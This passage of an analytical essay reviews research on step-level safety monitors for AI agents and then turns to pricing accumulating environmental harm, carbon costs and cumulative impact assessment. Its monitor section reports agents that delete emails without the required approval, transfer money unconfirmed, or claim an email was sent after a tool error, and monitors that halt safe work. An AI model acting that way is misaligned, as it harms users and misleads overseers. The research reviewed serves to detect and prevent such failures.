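On the SafetyDrift benchmark, whose runs build up to a violation over several steps, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazard action in 96.3 percent of unsafe runs and raised a false alarm in 3.7 percent of safe ones. Every monitor's detection and false-alarm rates on this benchmark are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test contained only 27 unsafe runs, of which DreamGuard caught 26. DreamGuard had also trained on other runs from the same benchmark. On ASSE-Security, where most hazards arise within one step and so give less warning, it intervened early in 34.8 percent of unsafe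 runs. Memory helped there, since a version without the recurrent state flagged 73.7 percent of safe runs, compared with 9.8 percent for the full system.

In the 96.3 percent figure, an intervention counts as a success however early it comes. On SafetyDrift, the successful interventions came an average of 3.63 steps before the hazard, so some must have come at least four steps before it, where the training labels were 0. An alarm that early may be useful foresight, or it may stop legitimate work that the agent could have finished.

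### Labels for when to intervene

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by marking three moments in each unsafe run. The *signal* is the first step at which the risk is visible, the *boundary* is the step that breaks the rules, and the *last preventable step* is the last point at which intervening would prevent the harm. Suppose a company asks an agent to free up disk space. At step 4, the agent lists for deletion a folder with the only copy of some invoices. At step 6, it moves the folder to the bin without permission, and at step 9, it empties the bin. The monitor can let the agent continue, ask the user a question or stop the run, and its reward during training depends on the stage the run has reached.

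| Stage | Steps in the example | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | 1–3 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From signal to boundary | 4–5 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Boundary | 6 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After the boundary | 7–8 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last preventable step | 9 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Gu and colleagues tested the timing of interventions on 1,260 unsafe runs. In 29.3 percent of them, the larger of their two monitors first intervened at exactly the last step where the harm could still be prevented, and in 10.9 percent it missed the harm. Across five benchmarks, it left 74.8 percent of safe runs uninterrupted.

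In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) labelled partial runs instead of single steps. They cut each run at several decision points and had GPT-5.5 judge what had happened up to each cut. "Unsafe" means the record already gives enough evidence that harm will follow, and "potentially unsafe" means there is a real risk but no explicit harmful intent. About 45 percent of the 75,180 examples are safe, 25 percent unsafe and 30 percent potentially unsafe. Each example also includes a summary of what happened next. The monitor learns to forecast that summary and then to judge the run in light of its forecast. Training rewards a forecast for matching the real continuation and for leading to a correct judgement.

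One of their examples involves no bad intent. An agent sets up a computer to render lighting for a game, which requires an older graphics driver. Later it plans to install a newer driver for another job, which would break the earlier work. Installing the driver is harmful only because of what the agent did before.

Forecasting reduced the rate of missed harm, but the monitor still needed to see much of the run. Across three benchmarks, it missed harm in 28.0 percent of test cases when it saw the first quarter of a run, 17.5 percent when it saw half, and 7.2 percent when it could follow the run to the end. A version trained without forecasting missed harm in 14.9 percent. Giving the monitor a summary of the true continuation lowered the rate only to 5.2 percent, so most of the remaining errors did not come from poor forecasts.

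*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) allows a run to have several risky steps. It covers failures under benign conditions, such as an agent that transfers money without confirming the account or reports that an email was sent when the tool had returned an error. Its 430 risky runs contain 978 risky steps, about 2.3 each, and the average run in the benchmark has 24 steps. Models had to find the risky steps and name the type of fault. On a score out of 100 that penalises both missed steps and false alarms, no model exceeded 38, while trained people scored 73. An answer up to three steps away from the risky step counted as correct. The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the strongest available.

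Several risky steps in a run do not by themselves make its harm aggregate. Wang and colleagues made most of these runs by inserting one to three faults into a safe run, so each marked step contains its own mistake, which an annotator can describe. The restaurant example differs because no table's conversation contains a mistake.

### The assumption that some step is the harmful one

All of these projects assume that harm becomes concrete at an identifiable point in the run. The assumption is clearest in *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which generates its training runs from plans. Each plan marks one action as unsafe, and any plan without exactly one such action is redrawn. Sun and colleagues built every run in their benchmark to move from normal work, through an early signal, to a turn at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. Both the choice of labels and the rules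 for discarding runs favour harms that occur at a clear moment.

| Work | What the labels mark | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *DreamGuard* | First hazard step | Runs with no recoverable boundary, from timing measures |
| Gu and colleagues | Signal, boundary and last preventable step | Runs whose "unsafe" label the annotating model cannot support, from timing measures |
| Xiong and colleagues | Partial runs as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe | Generated runs that do not show the intended risk |
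| Wang and colleagues | One or more risky steps | Generated runs that three annotators do not all accept |
| Zheng and colleagues | One unsafe action | Plans without a unique unsafe action |
| Sun and colleagues | Earliest signal and trigger turn | Runs with label conflicts that fixed rules cannot resolve |

These are sensible ways to remove bad data, and many of the removed runs are probably just incoherent. But the same methods would also tend to remove runs whose harm has no clear moment. Wang and colleagues' three annotators disagreed about 331 of 1,147 candidate runs, and the benchmark excludes all 331. We can therefore learn little about aggregate harm from a high score on the remaining runs.

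Labels based on the first hazard step can handle an accumulating harm if there is one agent, a known threshold and a state that includes the accumulated stock. Suppose one company makes all thirty-one yearly additions of phosphorus to the model lake, and a gauge measures the level in the water. The first hazard step is year 31, when the lake tips. Under DreamGuard's rule, year 30 gets a label of 1, year 29 gets 0.51, year 28 gets 0.26 and the first twenty-seven years get 0, although the company added the same amount every year. A monitor that learned these labels would still warn in time, because the lake recovers if the additions stop after year 30.

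Now suppose that the additions are split among a thousand farms, and each farm's software has its own monitor. No farm's load tips the lake by itself, even in year 31. An annotator who must find a single action that crosses the boundary on its own will find none, and may well label all thousand runs safe. Training on those labels would teach a monitor to allow the fertilizer. Testing against them would penalize a monitor for a false alarm if it objected, even though objecting could save the lake.

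Matched pairs of runs have a similar limitation. Zheng and colleagues take an unsafe run, keep everything before the unsafe action and generate safe versions from that point on, one in which the agent refuses the risky action and another in which it finds a safe alternative. Gu and colleagues added 512 pairs that are identical up to the boundary, where one element differs, such as a permission or a recipient. Matched pairs are a good way to stop a monitor from treating a tool or a topic as dangerous in itself. But because each pair compares what happens with and without one decision, the labels record a kind of marginal contribution. If a harm is overdetermined, changing one act does not change the harm, so both runs would have to get the same label.

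The kinds of harm the data cover also limit the evidence. One of the ten harm categories that Gu and colleagues use is ecological damage, but they report that their training data contain essentially no examples of it, even after they added the 512 pairs to fill gaps. All six projects also judge one run at a time, so their scores could not reflect a harm like the jammed bridge, which arises only across many conversations.

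One good reason to keep the assumption for the harms it fits is that other people can check the labels. For three of its benchmarks, *DreamGuard* reports that two independent reviewers chose the same first hazard step in 80 to 88 percent of cases, and steps no more than one apart in 90 to 95 percent. It's hard to imagine reviewers agreeing as closely on how much one delivery of fertilizer contributed to a lake's pollution.

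A monitor also has to pick out which action to stop, because it can only allow, question or block the current one. A warning that the whole run is slightly harmful doesn't help it choose. If annotators spread the blame over every step that contributed, the monitor would learn to interrupt ordinary work. Gu and colleagues compared their system with two monitors that judge whole runs. Those monitors let very few harms through but flagged 59 and 65 percent of the safe runs, and few people would keep using an agent that was stopped so often without reason.

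Designers can sometimes create the identifiable step. If a regulator caps the phosphorus that each farm may spread in a season, the load that takes a farm over the cap is a clear first hazard step, which anyone with the farm's records can check. The cap works like the stopping point that Quinn told the self-torturer to choose in advance. A monitor can learn to enforce the cap, but someone has to work out where to set it from the condition of the lake, because labels on single runs don't contain that information.

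### Forgotten constraints in long runs

Long runs also produce a kind of failure that people could mistake for aggregate harm. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. At first the agent complies. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks it to resume the clean-up without repeating the rule, and the agent starts deleting emails without asking. Everyone involved is acting in good faith, and the rule still applies.

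To measure how often this happens, Shen and colleagues wrote 103 scenarios, each in four versions, and ran every version five times. The history was short or long, and the latest request either restated the rule or left it in the history. GPT-5.5 finished the task but broke the rule in 12.4 percent of runs when the history was long and the request did not restate the rule, compared with 1.0 percent in each of the other three versions.

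A case counts as GHOST only if the agent completes the task safely with the rule restated and unsafely in the matching run without the restatement. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 11.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 6.4 to 17.1). Four other large models had rates between 6.8 and 9.1 percent, and a small one, Qwen3.5-4B, had 27.8 percent. The comparison is persuasive because it separates forgetting the rule from a general inability to do the task safely.

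Risk can grow with the length of a run in two ways. A longer history can make the agent more likely to overlook the rule on any one occasion, as the rise from 1.0 to 12.4 percent suggests. A longer run also gives the agent more occasions to break the rule, so small chances of a violation compound, as they did for the delivery robot crossing roads. Shen and colleagues prove that a violation eventually becomes certain if the minimum chances at successive opportunities add up to infinity, as they do when the chance never falls below some fixed level above zero. A violation need not become certain if the chance stays above zero but keeps shrinking. For example, if the chance were 1/4 at the first opportunity and halved at each one after that, the agent would have at least an even chance of never breaking the rule.

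A forgotten rule therefore leads to a rare harm rather than an aggregate one, since a single violation can be harmful on its own. An annotator can identify the first hazard step, which is the first email the agent deleted without approval, and a per-step cost of 1 for every such deletion would be correct. The agent has only lost track of the information that makes the step hazardous.

Shen and colleagues' remedy is a simple safeguard called STAR-Guard. It stores each rule when the user states it, adds the rule to any later request it applies to, and checks proposed actions against it before they take effect. With this safeguard, GPT-5.5 completed no task unsafely in their tests. But reminders of a rule would not prevent harm that builds up from actions that all follow it, as in the example of the thousand farmers and the lake.

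The two problems can occur together when the forgotten rule concerns a total, such as a monthly spending limit. Repeating the rule before every purchase then helps only if the agent also has access to the amount already spent by all agents that share the budget, including itself.

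## Putting a price on each addition to a growing stock of harm

A cap on phosphorus or a monthly spending limit works only if somebody sets the total and keeps count. Economists usually propose instead to estimate how much harm one more unit does and charge that amount to whoever adds it.

### Pigou's tax and Coase's objection

An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an act that falls on people other than the person who chose it. Suppose a farmer buys fertilizer at $30 a bag and keeps spreading it until another bag would add less than $30 to the harvest. If every bag also does $8 of damage to a lake, the last few bags cost more in total than they add to the harvest, but the farmer doesn't pay for the damage and so has no reason to use fewer. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou described this as a gap between the private and the social product of a resource. People acting in their own interest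 equalize private returns across uses, which equalizes social returns only where private and social returns are the same.

The remedy is a Pigouvian tax equal to the marginal damage, here $8 a bag. The farmer then stops when another bag would add less than $38, without needing to know anything about lakes.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that this approach considers the harm to only one side. A factory's smoke harms its neighbours, but stopping the smoke harms the factory, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. Suppose a farm gains $300 a year by fertilizing a field beside a lake, and the resulting weeds cost a hotel $500 in lost bookings. If the hotel could move its beach to a clean bay for $100, that would be the cheapest solution. A $500 tax would instead lead the farm to stop fertilizing and lose its $300 gain.

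If the farm and the hotel can bargain freely, they don't need the tax, because the hotel moves its beach whoever holds the legal right. If the farm has a right to fertilize, the hotel pays for the move. If the hotel has a right to clean water, the farm pays it between $100 and $300 to move.

Bargaining gets much harder as more people are involved. A thousand farms and ten thousand residents make ten million pairs of farm and resident. A deal with one farm achieves almost nothing if the other 999 keep polluting, and each resident would rather let the neighbours pay, since a clean lake benefits everyone. If the pollutant lasts for centuries, most of its victims have not yet been born and cannot bargain. *Understanding the problem of social cost* argues that Coase's essay makes most sense as an account of a world full of such *transaction costs*. Economists focused mainly on the essay's first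 four sections, which take up seven and a half of its forty-four pages.

For a diffuse harm, Coase's point is more useful as a warning about how to set the tax than as a reason to rely on bargaining. A regulator who ignores cheap precautions that the victims could take will set the tax too high.

### The price of a unit that lasts

The $8 in the farm example is harder to work out than it looks, because phosphorus does damage for as long as it stays in the lake. In *The Optimal Control of Pollution*, Keeler, Spence and Zeckhauser (1972) distinguished pollutants that do harm as a flow from those that do harm as a stock. Noise is the extreme case of a flow, since it vanishes as soon as its source stops. Spraying the insecticide DDT protects this year's crop, so its benefit comes from the flow, but its harm comes from the stock that stays in the environment. Society has to plan because it can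 control the spraying directly but not the stock.

The *shadow price* of a stock pollutant is the total future harm from adding one more unit now. Suppose each unit does damage d per year, a fraction δ of the stock decays each year, and β is the yearly discount factor. If the damage starts next year, the first year of it counts as βd today. A year later only 1 − δ of the unit remains, and its damage counts as β²(1 − δ)d. Carrying on in this way gives

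p = βd + β²(1 − δ)d + β³(1 − δ)²d + …

Each term is β(1 − δ) times the one before, so the sum is

p = βd / (1 − β(1 − δ)).

With d = 1 and δ = 0.01, the price is about 24 at β = 0.97 (0.97/0.0397) and about 50 at β = 0.99 (0.99/0.0199). Without discounting, it would be 100. Keeler and colleagues derive a steady-state price in continuous time equal to marginal damage divided by r + b, where r is the discount rate and b is the decay rate. The two formulas agree if β = 1/(1 + r).

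| Share of the stock that decays each year | Price at β = 0.97 | Price at β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| 1% | 24.4 | 49.7 |
| 0% | 32.3 | 99.0 |

The discount factor has little effect on the price of a pollutant that disappears quickly, but it can double or triple the price of one that lasts. This is why discounting gets much more attention in debates about carbon dioxide than in debates about noise.

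The shadow price is a per-step signal for a harm that is both aggregate and delayed. If farm software pays p for every unit it adds to the lake, it pays on the day of spreading, although at β = 0.97 half of the harm the charge represents comes more than seventeen years later. As long as damage is proportional to the stock, the charges on a thousand farms add up to the whole discounted harm, so marginal and average shares don't conflict. The software doesn't need a gauge in the lake or a record of past seasons. It can also earn a credit of p for each unit it removes.

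But the transition contains none of the three numbers in the formula. Two of them, how fast phosphorus decays and how much damage it does, are facts about the lake over the coming decades, and the third, β, is a judgement about how much those decades matter. So someone has to supply a model of the future before the first day can be scored.

Reinforcement learning has a familiar name for a summary of the future. Let J(S) be the discounted harm to expect from a stock S if nobody adds to it. It is this year's harm plus the discounted harm from what remains next year:

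J(S) = dS + βJ((1 − δ)S), which gives J(S) = dS / (1 − β(1 − δ)).

J is a value function for harm. A unit of harm added today joins the stock next year, so its price is β times the slope of J. Economists define the price of carbon the same way. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) defines it as the derivative of its model's objective with respect to emissions in a given year.

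Conrad (2001), in *The Optimal Path of Energy and CO2 Taxes for Intertemporal Resource Allocation*, gives the general rule that the price of adding a unit today is the sum of the discounted marginal damages at every later date. This sum is harder to calculate when damage isn't proportional to the stock. If another unit does more damage in a dirtier lake, today's price depends on how much everyone else will add in future.

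The right price for an addition may also depend on how much pollution has already accumulated. In Keeler and colleagues' model of DDT, the best policy when the stock is high is to ban the chemical until the stock decays to a critical level, then allow a gradually increasing amount. A permanent ban is not optimal in the model, though it may be close to optimal for a chemical that decays as slowly as DDT. A fixed label of "harmful" or "harmless" for spraying would therefore be wrong at some point.

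### A formula for carbon

The *social cost of carbon* is the shadow price of carbon dioxide. Most researchers calculate it with large simulations of the economy and climate, but Golosov, Hassler and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Taxes on Fossil Fuel in General Equilibrium*, found a formula short enough to work out by hand:

price = Y × γ × [ φ_L / (1 − β) + (1 − φ_L)φ₀ / (1 − β(1 − φ)) ].

Y is world output and γ is the fraction of output lost for each extra unit of carbon in the air. The geometric sum from the lake example appears twice in the brackets, without the β in the numerator because damage starts at once. The first term covers the share φ_L that stays in the air practically forever, estimated at 20 percent. The second covers about another 31 percent, which decays slowly, with half of it left after 300 years. The formula omits the rest, which leaves the air within a decade.

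The model, which counts time in decades, gives a price of $56.9 per ton of carbon when world output is $70 trillion a year and people's preference for the present is 1.5 percent a year. At 0.1 percent, the price is $496. (A ton of carbon makes about 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide, so these are about $16 and $135 per ton of CO₂.) The fifth of the emission that stays in the atmosphere permanently accounts for roughly 40 percent of the price at the higher rate and two thirds at the lower one.

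Future output, technology, population and the amount of carbon already in the air are all missing from the formula. Four assumptions remove them:

- The value of an extra dollar falls in proportion as people get richer (logarithmic utility).
- Each extra unit of carbon destroys the same percentage of whatever output remains.
- The carbon in the air is a weighted sum of past emissions.
- People save a constant share of income.

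The first two assumptions matter most. In an economy twice as rich, warming destroys twice as many dollars, but each dollar matters half as much, so the effects cancel exactly. The second assumption removes the existing stock from the calculation, but it is an approximation. Each extra ton warms the planet a little less than the one before, while each extra degree does more damage, and these effects roughly offset each other over the range that Golosov and colleagues consider.

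When damage is uncertain, the price depends only on the average of the possible damages, weighted by their probabilities. Golosov and colleagues put a probability of 6.8 percent on catastrophic damage, meaning a loss of 30 percent of output at 6°C of warming. At the 1.5 percent discount rate, the price would be $489 per ton of carbon if the catastrophic case were certain and $25.3 if the moderate case were. The weighted average is about $57, which is the price to charge until people learn which case is true.

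### Why the estimates differ

Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that a ton of CO₂ emitted in 2020 costs $66 if current policies continue and $50 under the best policy in their model. The second figure is lower because a ton does less damage in a cooler world. The US Environmental Protection Agency put the cost at $190 in 2023, according to Earth911's *The price tag on a ton of carbon*. Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2026) estimate a much higher cost, about $1,013 according to Down To Earth's *US emissions caused over $10tn in global economic damage since 1990*.

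In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (2024), Moore, Drupp and colleagues collected 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies. The median was $39, but a few very high estimates raised the mean to $132. They then asked the researchers behind the studies which features a good model should have, and reweighted the estimates to match the answers. This raised the mean to $283, with 90 percent of the distribution between $32 and $874.

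Their analysis also shows why the estimates disagree. Discounting accounted for 25 percent of the variation they could explain. The choice of model and uncertainty about which model is right together accounted for another 24 percent, and whether warming lowers output once or slows its growth accounted for 13 percent. The harm from slower growth accumulates. An economy that loses 1 percent of output in one year and then recovers has lost very little, but one that grows 1 percentage point more slowly for thirty years ends up about a quarter smaller than it would have been.

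Tol (2025), in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, used a larger collection and got a weighted mean of only $207 per ton of carbon, or about $56 per ton of CO₂. Part of the gap is probably because Tol excludes any estimate above what people could afford to pay. Tol suspects that publication and citation habits have pushed estimates up, while the experts whom Moore and colleagues surveyed think published estimates are too low. A second paper, Tol (2025), in *Meta-emulation*, gives the experts some support, because the cost rises when the estimates are adjusted to match specialist research on climate damage, discounting and risk.

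Nobody has a reliable formula for the damage from warming that has not yet happened. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that 3°C would cost 3.1 percent of world output, and about half of that comes from their survey of published studies. They add 1 percentage point for tipping points and, as a judgement, 0.5 for what the studies leave out. Replacing 3.1 percent with 9, a figure from another review, raises their best-policy price from $50 to $124. Estimates can also omit whole categories of harm. Good Morning America's *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (2026) reports a calculation that adds $46.2 per ton for the ocean alone, for a total of $97.2.

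Even a rough price attaches a number to one small act, which the philosophers' cases made look impossible. Burke and colleagues estimate that someone who took one long-haul flight a year for the past decade caused about $25,000 of damage by 2100, with a range of $6,000 to $77,000. They also find that a ton emitted in 1990 had done about $184 of damage by 2020, and they expect it to do about $1,840 more by 2100. Someone who paid only for the damage up to 2020 would have paid for about a tenth of the total expected by 2100. Removing the ton helps less the longer it is delayed, because the harm already done remains.

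### The dispute over the discount rate

The model behind the $66 estimate gives $32 at a constant discount rate of 5 percent, $87 at 3 percent, $176 at 2 percent and $485 at 1 percent. These rates discount goods, and they combine *pure time preference* with an allowance for growth. Pure time preference gives people's well-being less weight merely because it comes later. Growth matters because an extra dollar means less to richer descendants. The 1.5 and 0.1 percent in the carbon formula are rates of pure time preference alone.

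The economist William Nordhaus took a rate of 1.5 percent largely from market interest rates, which reflect how people trade the present against the future. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review for the British government used 0.1 percent, on the moral ground that later generations count as much as the present one. Measuring the climate more precisely would not settle this disagreement. Golosov and colleagues point out that if Stern's low rate is right, people are saving too little for the future in general, and a government that applied the rate consistently would subsidize saving as well as tax carbon.

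The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Social Cost of Carbon* criticizes the EPA's higher values for relying on forecasts of 300 years or more and giving those distant years more weight. The concern about forecasts is fair, but a high discount rate is a poor way to address it because it also shrinks damage that is certain. At 5 percent, $1,000 of certain damage a century from now counts as about $8 today.

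One could also survey people about their attitudes to time and risk. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) uses such answers from 79,272 respondents to calculate a separate cost for each. Combining the results is another problem, because averaging the prices gives a different answer from averaging the discount rates. For a pollutant that decays by 1 percent a year, the lake formula gives 50 at a discount rate of 1 percent and 16.7 at 5 percent, an average of 33. At the average rate of 3 percent, it gives 25. Surveys also can't include future generations, who have the most at stake.

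### Thresholds

A price works well when each unit does a little more damage than the last. Additions to the model lake are harder to price because the lasting damage comes from crossing a threshold. If everyone knew the threshold and the future additions exactly, the part of the price that covers tipping the lake would be zero for nearly every load, just as each farm's marginal contribution was zero.

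As in Kagan's argument about chickens, uncertainty makes the price usable again, because a regulator can charge each load for its chance of tipping the lake. *Optimal Green Shift, R&D-Generated Growth, and the Risk of Environmental Disaster* (Palokangas, 2025) derives the best tax for an economy in which pollution raises the risk of a single, permanent disaster. The tax combines a charge for the ordinary damage that pollution does with a precautionary charge for the added risk. The precautionary charge ends once the disaster has happened, because there is nothing left to prevent, so an agent that paid this tax would find polluting cheaper just after the lake was lost.

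The precautionary charge depends on an accurate estimate of risk, and data from before a disaster are little help in locating the threshold. Barrage and Nordhaus use a smooth damage function, fitted for warming up to 4°C, and acknowledge that it doesn't capture thresholds. Conrad instead has damage rise sharply as the remaining capacity of the atmosphere approaches zero, so the price climbs steeply before the limit is reached. This gives an agent good warning if the modeller has put the limit in the right place.

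Prices can also be locally right when a better outcome is possible. In one of Keeler and colleagues' examples, two steady states satisfy the conditions for an optimum. In the "Golden Age", society spends 7 percent of its output on cleaning up and has a pollution stock of 1,230. In the "Murky Age", it spends nothing on cleaning up, consumes 18 percent more and has a pollution stock of 4,561. Welfare is slightly higher in the Golden Age, but at the Murky Age's prices no one has an incentive to move away from the Murky Age.

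### A price or a limit on quantity

A regulator who distrusts the price can limit the total instead. With perfect knowledge the choice makes no difference, because every price leads to some quantity. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed which works better when the regulator is unsure what polluters gain from polluting. If they gain more than expected, a tax lets pollution rise too far, while a fixed limit doesn't let it rise at all. The average advantage of the tax is

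σ²(c − b) / (2c²),

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error, b is how steeply marginal damage rises with each unit of pollution, and c is how steeply the marginal gain from polluting falls.

Suppose the regulator misjudges the marginal gain by $10 and c is 2. If marginal damage rises gently, with b = 0.5, the mistake costs society $1.25 under a tax and $20 under a limit. If it rises steeply, with b = 8, the mistake costs $80 under a tax and $5 under a limit.

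A price usually suits a long-lived stock better than a limit does, because one year's emissions are a small part of the total and hardly change the damage from the next ton. Near a threshold, a limit is the better choice. Barrage and Nordhaus treat a temperature limit as equivalent to a damage curve with a sharp kink. Holding warming below 2°C raises their 2020 carbon price from $50 to about $75. A 1.5°C limit would raise it to $3,557, which they take as a sign that the target is out of reach. These prices depend on the limit someone chose, as does the Lagrange multiplier on a safety budget.

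Golosov and colleagues add that a government needs less information to set a tax than to set a limit on quantity. Their formula for the tax uses only a discount rate, a damage estimate and the rate at which carbon leaves the air. To choose the right quantity, a government would also have to predict fuel reserves, population and the progress of clean technology. The argument is strong for carbon as they model it, but they assume there is no threshold like the one at which a lake tips. A government that worries about such a threshold can cap the total and let polluters trade permits, so that trading sets the price.

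## How environmental assessment handles cumulative impacts

Many governments rely on environmental assessments to add up the effects of everyone's activities on a lake or river. An agency carries out these studies before it approves a project such as a dam, road or mine. Most of them begin with that one project, so they can miss aggregate harm for the same reason that a safety signal that scores one step can.

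### The tyranny of small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn described the problem in his 1966 essay *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*. A passenger railway was once the only reliable way to get in and out of Ithaca, New York, in all weather. In good weather many travellers drove, flew or took the bus, so the railway lost money on the service and closed it. No traveller had chosen to lose the service, because each had decided only how to make one trip at a time, and no single trip was enough to close it.

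To test whether the closure was a mistake, Kahn proposed asking all the residents how much they would have pledged each year to keep the trains. Suppose the line lost $200,000 a year and 20,000 people would each have pledged $15, or $300,000 in total. The town then lost something it valued at more than the cost of keeping it, because the railroad had never charged residents for the option of taking a train in the next snowstorm. If they would have pledged only $5 each, the closure was sensible. Many small decisions can therefore add up to a good result or a bad one, and telling which requires assessing the total separately.

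In 1982 the ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the environment. Between 1950 and 1970, the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half their marshland as landowners converted hundreds of small tracts one by one. Nobody had planned the overall loss, and the public might well have voted against it. Odum said lakes became polluted in the same way, first from a sewage outfall, then from a housing development, a highway and some more fields. He wanted bodies responsible for the whole marsh or lake to make such decisions. But politicians find it easier to rule on one tract of land than on a coastline, so higher bodies tend to hand the decisions back down.

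The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the effects of their major projects. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued rules for these studies. It defined a *cumulative impact* as the effect of a project when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever takes them. It also noted that such impacts can come from actions that are "individually minor but collectively significant".

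### A river with room for one more farm

For example, suppose a farm applies for a thirty-year permit to take 3 cubic metres of water a second from a river.

The assessor first chooses what to protect, which practitioners call the *valued component*. Here it is the river's salmon. The study starts from what the salmon need and looks for everything that affects those needs, rather than starting from the farm's pumps and ditches.

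The assessors next choose the area and period to study. The salmon swim from the sea to their spawning grounds in late summer, so the study has to cover that whole stretch of river in that season, for all thirty years of the permit. Using the river's average flow over the year can hide the problem. If that average is 400 cubic metres a second, the farm would take less than 1 percent of it, but it would take a larger share in late summer, when the river is lower and the salmon are migrating.

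The assessor then sets a *baseline*, the condition from which to measure change, and lists the other demands on the river. Here the baseline is the late-summer flow before anyone took water.

| | Change | Flow left |
|---|---|---|
| Natural late-summer flow | | 100 |
| Older farms | −15 | 85 |
| Town water supply | −6 | 79 |
| Factory with a permit, not yet running | −3 | 76 |
| Drier climate over thirty years | −4 | 72 |
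| Proposed farm | −3 | 69 |

Suppose biologists find that the salmon can't cross the shallows when the flow is below 70. The farm would take 3 units, less than 4 percent of today's flow of 79, and someone studying the farm alone would probably call that minor. But the table shows that only 2 more units can be taken from the river without blocking the salmon.

Biology can determine how much the river can spare, but somebody still has to decide how to divide it among the users. If the regulator limits the new farm to 2 units, the newest user takes the whole cut, although the older farms take five times as much as the new one has asked for. This is sequential scoring again. The regulator could instead cut everyone by the same proportion. The four users want 27 units and the river can spare 26, so each would give up just under 4 percent.

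US water law has a version of this budget for pollution. For a river or lake that fails its quality standard, regulators set a *total maximum daily load*, which is the most of a pollutant that the water can receive and still meet the standard. They divide it as

total load = discharges from pipes + runoff from land + margin of safety.

The margin of safety allows for uncertainty. Such a budget represents an accumulating harm well, but it still needs enforcement. Federal permits cover discharges from pipes but mostly leave out farm runoff, which supplies nearly all of the phosphorus in a river like the Maumee.

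### Where the method breaks down

Assessors have often left out cumulative impacts. McCold and Holman (1995) read 89 short federal assessments and found that only 35 mentioned cumulative impacts, and nearly half of those 35 offered no evidence for their conclusions. Cooper and Sheate (2002) read 50 British environmental statements. About half used the term or a similar one, but fewer than one in five discussed the impacts. Both reviews are old, and more assessments probably include a section on cumulative impacts now. But Duinker and Greig (2006), writing about Canada, doubted that better sections would help much as long as the developer of a single project has to write them, since a developer has little reason to study other developers' projects and no power to change them.

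Assessors can also choose the wrong baseline. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named *shifting baseline syndrome*, a habit among his colleagues. Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measured losses from there, so nobody recognized the whole decline.

The same thing can happen to the river even if no one forgets the earlier flow. Suppose each new study uses the current flow as its baseline, and the regulator approves any project that takes no more than 5 percent of it. Three projects that each took the full 5 percent would reduce the flow from 79 to 75.1, then 71.3, then 67.7, and the third would stop the salmon. After ten such projects the flow would be about 47, even though each study would have correctly reported a change of 5 percent.

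The natural river is an incomplete baseline because often nobody measured it, and the town is not going to move. A sensible study would use both baselines, the natural one to judge how much the river has already been harmed and the present one to judge what the new farm would change.

Thresholds are a harder problem because many valued components have no agreed threshold. Suppose biologists agree only that salmon need a minimum flow somewhere between 60 and 80 units. If the true figure is 60, the river has 12 units to spare before the farm arrives. If it is 80, the river is already too low. The same evidence could therefore support either approving the farm or closing some of the older ones.

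Another fault of judging a project by the percentage it adds to the existing load is that the test becomes more lenient as the river gets dirtier. Two tonnes of a pollutant increase the load by 11 percent in a river that already carries 18 tonnes, but by only 2 percent in a river that carries 98. By contrast, McMahan thought that adding to a torture victim's pain was worse when the victim was already suffering greatly.

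### Eight chemicals at harmless doses

Toxicologists usually have thresholds, but they set them for one substance at a time. A chemical's *no-observed-effect concentration* is the highest tested dose at which an experiment finds no significant difference from untreated samples. In *Something from "Nothing"*, Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002) asked what happens when people are exposed to several chemicals, each below that level.

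Researchers chose eight substances that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, used in plastics, and genistein, found in soya. They mixed the chemicals in proportion to their strength, so that no single one could account for the result, and measured the response in yeast cells engineered to react to oestrogen. The mixture had a substantial effect, although each chemical was well below its own no-effect level.

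Silva and colleagues also compared ways of predicting the effect of a mixture. The most accurate was *concentration addition*, which treats each chemical as a diluted form of the others. If Eᵢ is the dose of chemical i that would produce some chosen effect by itself, a mixture with doses cᵢ produces the same effect when

c₁/E₁ + c₂/E₂ + … + c₈/E₈ = 1.

Each chemical can supply an eighth of an effective dose. Predictions based on adding up the eight chemicals' separate effects were clearly too low.

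Chemicals whose separate effects are too small to detect can have a large combined effect. Suppose a chemical's effect, as a fraction of its maximum, is x²/(1 + x²), where x is the dose divided by the dose that produces half the maximum effect. At x = 0.1 the effect is 1 percent, which an experiment could easily miss. Adding the separate effects of eight such chemicals gives 8 percent. But if the chemicals act like eight doses of one substance, the total dose is 0.8 and the effect is 39 percent. The designer of a safety signal can make the same mistake by estimating the harm of each act separately and then adding the estimates.

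The experiment used yeast, so it doesn't tell us how much these mixtures affect people, and chemicals that work by different routes may combine differently. But it does show that we can't infer a mixture is harmless just because every ingredient is below its no-effect level. That level depends partly on how small a difference the experimenters could detect.

### The American rule and its removal

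The 1978 definition lasted until 2020, when the first Trump administration removed it. The Biden administration restored it in April 2022. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 order under which the Council had issued its rules. The Council withdrew all of them the next month and made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026.

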